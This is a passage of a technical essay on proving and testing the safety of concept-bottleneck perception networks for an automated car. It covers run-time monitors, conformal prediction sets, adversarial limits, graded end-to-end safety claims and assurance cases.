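The check rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. TaxiNet had misread the heading in 1,143 of these, so more than half of the rejections were useful. But TaxiNet had misread the heading in 3,333 images in total, and about two-thirds of them passed the check. Heading accuracy rose from 70% on all images to 76% on those that passed.

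The model also assumes that each new image passes with the same probability of 82.1%, regardless of earlier results. The probability of ten failures in a row is then about three in 100 million. But if fog causes the first failure, the next nine images will probably fail too. The system will then abort much more often than the model predicts, which is safe only if it can stop without danger.

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng et al., 2020) uses a check of this kind as part of a proof. It verifies the last layers of a network on the assumption that the activations entering those layers stay within a region seen in data, and a monitor tests this assumption on each new image. The boxes that Mangal and colleagues drew around recorded embeddings would need the same kind of monitor.

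The monitor can't detect whether g has read an image inside the region correctly. If a red light in fog produces the same activations as an empty road, the monitor raises no alarm and the car drives on. Engineers therefore still need to measure an error rate, but if the car brakes safely at every alarm, that rate needs to include only the red lights that g misses without an alarm.

### Declining to answer

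A system can also carry the uncertainty in its concepts through to the final prediction and abstain if the result is too uncertain, as *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) proposes. If a person then confirms the uncertain concepts, the model may be able to answer. This suits the knee x-rays because a radiologist can look at a possible bone spur and decide whether it is there.

Nobody can do this for a car approaching a junction, so abstaining has to mean braking. Suppose g gives "red light" and "car in front" a probability of 0.1 each. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, and a cautious car would brake although neither concept reaches 0.5. Much like lowering the detection threshold, this reduces missed red lights but causes more false alarms, which the safety requirement allows. It doesn't help when g gives a real red light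 a probability of 0.001, and a network can be confidently wrong in this way.

### Sets of possible concepts

Conformal prediction, which Kang and colleagues used for labels, can guarantee that a set of values omits the true one at most, say, 10% of the time, even if the network's probabilities are unreliable. A program takes 99 labelled images that the network didn't train on, gives each a score that is high when the network assigned a low probability to the true value, and finds the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the set contains every value whose score is no higher than that. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its true value's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the true value in the set.

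Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) apply this to concept-based models with logical rules in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*. They build a set for each concept and combine these into a set of concept vectors. By the union bound, the combined set omits the true vector with probability at most the sum of the separate error rates. For 112 concepts and a total of 10%, each concept's set may omit the true value only 0.09% of the time. At that rate, with fewer than 1,119 calibration images per concept, every set has to include both "yes" and "no".

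Their method, COCOCO, makes the sets smaller by using the rules. It also builds a set of labels, then removes every concept vector that leads to no label in that set, and every label that no remaining vector supports. One pass is enough. Here are the results for the concept vectors, with both sets built to have 90% coverage:

| Task | Average size before | Average size after | True vector included before | True vector included after |
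|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays | 5.30 | 2.90 | 91% | 83% |
| RIVAL-10 photographs | 6.33 | 5.85 | 92% | 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.06 | 53.49 | 90% | 83% |
| Digits with a reasoning shortcut | 100.00 | 12.13 | 100% | 90% |

Coverage falls because the label set is sometimes wrong, and the program then removes the true concept vector too. The theory guarantees only 80% coverage after the revision, even if the rules are correct and complete.

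The digit results show the danger of reasoning shortcuts. The original network named both digits correctly only 13% of the time, and the first set contained all 100 possible pairs. A user who saw that set would know the network's concepts were useless. But finding this out required images with correct concept labels, which such systems usually lack.

For readers who prefer a short list, Bortolotti and colleagues also provide a version in which the user chooses the maximum size of the sets. With at most two labels and five concept vectors for each chest x-ray, the sets included the true label 91% of the time and the true concepts 89%, compared with guaranteed averages of 82% and 77%.

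For the car, coverage matters more than brevity. The car could brake whenever any vector in the set makes f brake. If the set is {(0, 0), (1, 0)}, for example, it brakes because it can't rule out a red light. Suppose now that a red light is present and the set contains the true vector. The proof about f says that this vector leads to braking, so the car brakes. It can fail only when the set omits the true vector, which gives

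P(unsafe output) ≤ P(true vector not in the set).

This combines the proof with the measured guarantee neatly, and it works better with the larger, unrevised sets.

The guarantee is still an average over all images. If 10% of images show a red light, a set with 90% coverage could omit the true vector at every red light and include it everywhere else. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating separately on images with red lights, and separately again for night and rain if they have enough data. The calibration images and the new image must also be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. A change in the weather or a run of frames from one junction violates this condition.

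### Why an attacker is not covered

All of these rates apply to images that were not chosen to exploit g's weaknesses, whereas an attacker looks for images that g gets wrong. If g misses one red light in a thousand, an attacker needs only one of the images it misses, or a small change that makes g miss the light in an ordinary image. The success rates that Sinha and colleagues report suggest that such changes are common, but they add almost nothing to an error rate measured on random photographs, which almost never contain them.

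The other safeguards fail for related reasons. A sticker on a traffic light appears in every frame, so taking another picture doesn't help. A model that treats errors in different frames as independent therefore badly underestimates the danger. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can search for an image that fools g while keeping the activations inside the region the monitor permits. Ordinary conformal sets lose their guarantee because the attacked image no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration images.

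Engineers can measure an error rate that covers any attacker who changes an image by at most ε. They draw random test images as before, but count an image as correct only if a verifier also proves that the answer stays right for every change of up to ε. The best network for classifying small photographs in the 2026 verification competition has an error rate of 34% by this measure, for changes of up to 2/255.

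## What end-to-end claim a bottleneck system can support

A manufacturer that has proved f correct and measured g's errors still has to decide what to claim about the car. Five possible claims follow, worded as an engineer could write them in a safety document.

| | Exact wording | Assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | For every camera image, f requests a braking force between 0 and b. | The car runs the code that the engineers checked. | A proof about the last step of f, which caps the force. |
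| (b) | For every camera image, if g outputs r = 1, then f outputs "brake". | As for (a), and the proof covers every value f can receive, including any bypass. | The four-row check if f receives rounded concepts, otherwise verification of f over the full range. |
| (c) | For each photograph on list L, f gives the same output for every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than ε. | The verifier is sound, including for the car's rounded arithmetic, and the car runs the verified weights. | Joint verification of g and f around each photograph. |
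| (d) | With 95% confidence, f outputs "drive on" despite a red light or a car in front in at most 0.25% of images from operating domain D. | The test images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images on the road, their labels are right, and nobody attacks the system. | A proof about f with measured miss rates for both concepts, or a direct test of the output. |
| (e) | Whenever a red light faces the car, f outputs "brake". | g never outputs (0, 0) at a red light. | None known. |

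Every claim in the table stops at the output of f. Whether the car then slows down depends on the brakes, which engineers test in other ways.

Claim (d) contains two probabilities. The 0.25% concerns images on the road, and the 95% concerns the luck of the test, since an unrepresentative sample can make a bad predictor look good. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, recommend writing out both:

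P_tests( P_images(no failure) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With α at 0.25% and δ at 5%, a direct test of the output would need about 1,200 independent images without a failure. A measured rate without a confidence limit is weaker evidence. In the experiments in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) found that single estimates of common performance measures tend to be too optimistic.

### Why no method supports the last claim

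Claim (e) is easy to prove for a car that always brakes, but no method fully proves it for a car that sometimes drives on. The proof about f does not show that g detects every red light. Joint verification covers only small sets of images around labelled photographs, and a specification network may itself miss a red light. Statistical tests cannot rule out exceptions, and a run-time monitor can pass an image that g has misread.

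Improving these methods would not let them support (e) as worded, because a lorry can hide the traffic light from the camera. Engineers would have to restrict (e) to visible red lights, and nobody has a formula over pixels that defines those either.

Li and colleagues describe the missing step in general terms. An abstract guarantee concerns a model and the data behind it, while an operational guarantee concerns the real system in its real surroundings:

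abstract guarantee and assumption ⇒ operational guarantee.

For the car, (b) would imply (e) if g output r = 1 at every red light, but a single missed red light makes that assumption false. As Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), if a perception system leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, later reasoning can be formally correct about a world without the pedestrian.

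### The same claims for a network without a bottleneck

Claims (a), (c) and (d) don't mention concepts, so engineers can seek all three for an ordinary network N that maps images directly to braking. A cap on the output gives (a). For (c), a verifier can analyse N around listed photographs, which probably takes about as much computation as analysing a bottleneck model, because g makes up nearly all of that model. A test of the output gives (d). Claim (b) has no counterpart because it refers to a value r, which N doesn't have.

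An engineer could supply one by adding a separate red-light detector that applies the brakes whenever it outputs r = 1, regardless of N. Claim (b) then holds by construction, but N could still brake on an empty road for unknown reasons. In the bottleneck car, the proof about f also establishes the converse, that the car brakes only if g reports a red light or a car in front. Only the converse requires every path from the image to the output to go through the concepts.

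The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy, which makes (d) harder to support. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) trained a bottleneck model with rounded concepts to recognise German traffic signs, along with an ordinary network of the same design as its concept predictor. Over 50 runs, average accuracy was 97.34% with the bottleneck and 99.06% without it, so the bottleneck model made almost three times as many errors. In the best runs (98.15% and 99.55%), it made about four times as many. They expect better tuning to narrow the gap. On this evidence, a manufacturer that needs only (a), (c) and (d) would do better with the ordinary network.

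### One error rate for many rules

The bottleneck may be worth this cost when several rules use the same concepts. Let c be the true concept values for an image x. For any rule f,

P(f(g(x)) ≠ f(c)) ≤ P(g(x) ≠ c),

because f can give a different answer only if at least one concept is wrong. The right-hand side doesn't contain f. One measurement therefore limits the errors of every rule over these concepts, including rules that engineers write after the test. With an ordinary network, a new rule usually means new labels, more training and another test.

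In the traffic-sign example, g got at least one of its 43 concepts wrong on 342 of the 12,630 test images (2.7%). The model named the wrong sign on 285 of those images (2.3% of the total) and on no others. Any other exact rule over the same concepts, such as slowing down at every triangular sign, would also be wrong on at most 2.7% of the test images.

This limit is an average, and a new rule may depend on the images that g gets wrong. If the rule matters on only 1% of images, g could misread all of them without exceeding 2.7%. Correlated concepts increase this risk. Raman and colleagues prove that when two concepts are correlated strongly enough, a predictor can have a low error for one while using only the other. In their example, a predictor for "circular fruit" detects only whether the fruit is red. Its measured error is low on data where red and circular fruit nearly always coincide,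 but it would fail under a rule about green apples.

For a single rule, measuring the right-hand side also takes more work than testing the output directly, because someone has to label every concept in each test image. Average accuracy is no substitute for this measurement because, as *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) points out, it doesn't show whether the errors fall on the same images. Testing each concept on its own set of images doesn't solve this, because the separate limits add up.

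### Combinations that no test set contains

A proof about f also covers combinations of concepts that no test set contains. For example, 112 yes-or-no concepts have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, too many to collect images of them all. The proof can expose faults in f that testing would miss, such as the car's three-concept layer not braking when g outputs both a red and a green light but no car.

But nobody has measured g's errors on those combinations either. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is What You Certify*, tested how serious this is. They used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which each of 50 species has its own combination of five parts, such as beak, wing and tail. They left ten species out of training but kept every variant of every part, so the unseen species were new combinations of familiar parts.

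The decision layer was a table listing each species' parts. It returned a species only if exactly one matched the parts the network reported, and otherwise abstained. The table was correct by construction, so the equivalent of claim (b) held for every image.

On familiar species, a jointly trained bottleneck model identified each part with 94% to 99% accuracy. On the unseen species, its accuracy fell to 81% for wings and 26% for tails. The system named a species for 46% of these images, and 93% of those names were wrong, partly because the model had learned which parts usually appear together. In one image, it reported the wing that had appeared with the bird's beak in training, and the table then returned a familiar species. In 75% of its errors on parts, the model reported a part that usually appeared with another of the bird's parts, compared with 60% expected by chance.

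Ngo and colleagues greatly reduced the errors by giving each part its own network, which received only a cropped image of that part. This system named a species for 52% of the images and was wrong 0.4% of the time. Cropping accounts for only part of the improvement, because these networks were also trained only on visible parts and could report a part as missing. With both advantages, the joint model was still wrong 60% of the time, but separate networks that received the whole image were wrong 5.6% of the time. On real traffic signs, the remedy reduced wrong answers only from 99.8% to 67%, which Ngo and colleagues consider far too high.

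A correct decision layer matters once the concept readings are good. Ngo and colleagues found that, with the readings from the cropped images, replacing 5% of the table's entries with wrong ones raised the error rate from 0.5% to 4.4%. But on species the models had seen in training, the table gave no advantage over an ordinary network.

The reported parts also determine the minimum number of misreadings behind a wrong answer. This minimum, d, is the smallest number of reported parts that rule out any one rival species. If the answer is wrong, the true species is one of the rivals, so the d or more reports that ruled it out were all misreadings. Among the birds, none of the 1,195 answers with d of at least 2 was wrong. But on the traffic signs, all 29 answers for unseen signs with d = 2 were wrong, and in 16 of them one network had misread both the pictogram and the text. A high d is therefore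 reassuring only if the misreadings don't share a cause. The car doesn't have even this protection at a red light with no car in front, because one wrong value turns (1, 0) into (0, 0).

To support claim (d) for rare combinations, engineers have to find or stage those combinations and test g on them, because the proof about f only removes the need to test f.

### A safety case built on a concept bottleneck

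A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Goal Structuring Notation, a popular way to draw one, starts from a top goal and divides it into smaller goals until evidence supports each of them, as *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains. Verification results traditionally serve as evidence at the bottom of such arguments, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026).

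Costa de Araujo and colleagues, some of whom work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, built a safety case around their traffic-sign model. Its purpose is to recognise roadwork signs so that the car can hand control back to the driver. They adapted a general argument that Burton and Herd had proposed in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). The top goal, G1, is that the system satisfies its safety requirements in the defined context. Five goals support it:

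- G2: the developers have dealt with gaps in the specification.
- G3: the training and test data are sufficient.
- G4: the design deals with weaknesses in performance.
- G5: the system has demonstrated the required performance.
- G6: the system detects failures during operation and limits their effects.

The concept predictor appears mainly under G5, though none of these goals is specifically about it. There, the bottleneck adds four requirements to the usual ones for roadwork signs: on images of these signs, g must detect the white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol, each with recall above a chosen threshold. Under G4 and G6, simple rules flag implausible combinations, such as a sign with two shapes.

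The evidence consists of tests and these rules, with no proof about f. Costa de Araujo and colleagues conclude that the model correctly classifies "any set of correctly predicted concepts", because no test image had all its concepts right and its label wrong. They could have checked this completely by running f on only 43 combinations of concepts, since each of the 43 classes of sign is defined by one combination.

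The best bottleneck model built by Costa de Araujo and colleagues misclassified one roadwork sign. It detected the background, the border and the shape but not the construction symbol, so f output "yield". That is the right answer for the three concepts f received, so a proof about f would have succeeded. The run-time rules would not have flagged the error either, because a yield sign is a plausible combination of concepts. The researchers acknowledge that the concept predictor "can still be considered black-box".

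They nevertheless overstate one of the benefits listed under G2, the "ability to fully specify high-dimensional images through human-understandable concepts". The 43 concepts specify which features define each class of sign, but only labelled examples specify which images show those features.

*The missing link* (2021) presents a template for perception systems that could give the predictor its own goals. The template's claims are limits on probabilities, and mathematics connects each limit to the ones below it, so only the evidence at the bottom involves generalising from data. For the car, the top goal would be claim (d), with its limit of 0.25% of images. The goals below it would be limits of 0.1% for missed red lights and 0.15% for missed cars, each with its own tests. The proof about f would justify dividing the top goal this way, so it would connect the goals to each other instead of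 being one more piece of evidence at the bottom.

### Stating what a guarantee assumes

Published guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems seldom include explicit assumptions about perception. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time safety. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, which they divided into four groups.

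| Group | What the assumptions concern | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Whether the mathematical model fits the system, including its neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults, and outside tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Dynamics, starting state, timing and the limits of the controls | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensors and perception | 8.5% |

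Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees. The sample probably overrepresents papers on modelling and verification, and Li and colleagues note that page limits may explain some of the omissions.

For the car, claim (b) relies on assumptions from the first group, such as the assumption that the car runs the verified version of f. Claims (d) and (e) also need assumptions from the last group. Li and colleagues recommend stating the minimum detection rate for safety-critical objects and showing how the guarantee changes with that rate. For example, if g missed 2% of red lights instead of 1%, the limit in (d) would rise from 0.25% to 0.35%.

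Zheng and colleagues, who set out a research agenda and report no new experiments, want the network to pass on such information at runtime. The value r = 1 would come with its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid, and g could also output "unknown", in which case the car could brake. They also argue that proofs and test statistics differ too much to merge into a single confidence score, and that an assurance case should instead show which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on.

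Keeping the evidence separate also helps when engineers change the car. If they retrain only g, claims (a) and (b) still hold, but they have to verify (c) and test (d) again. If they change only f, they have to repeat the proofs but not the concept tests. Retraining an ordinary network invalidates the evidence for both (c) and (d).
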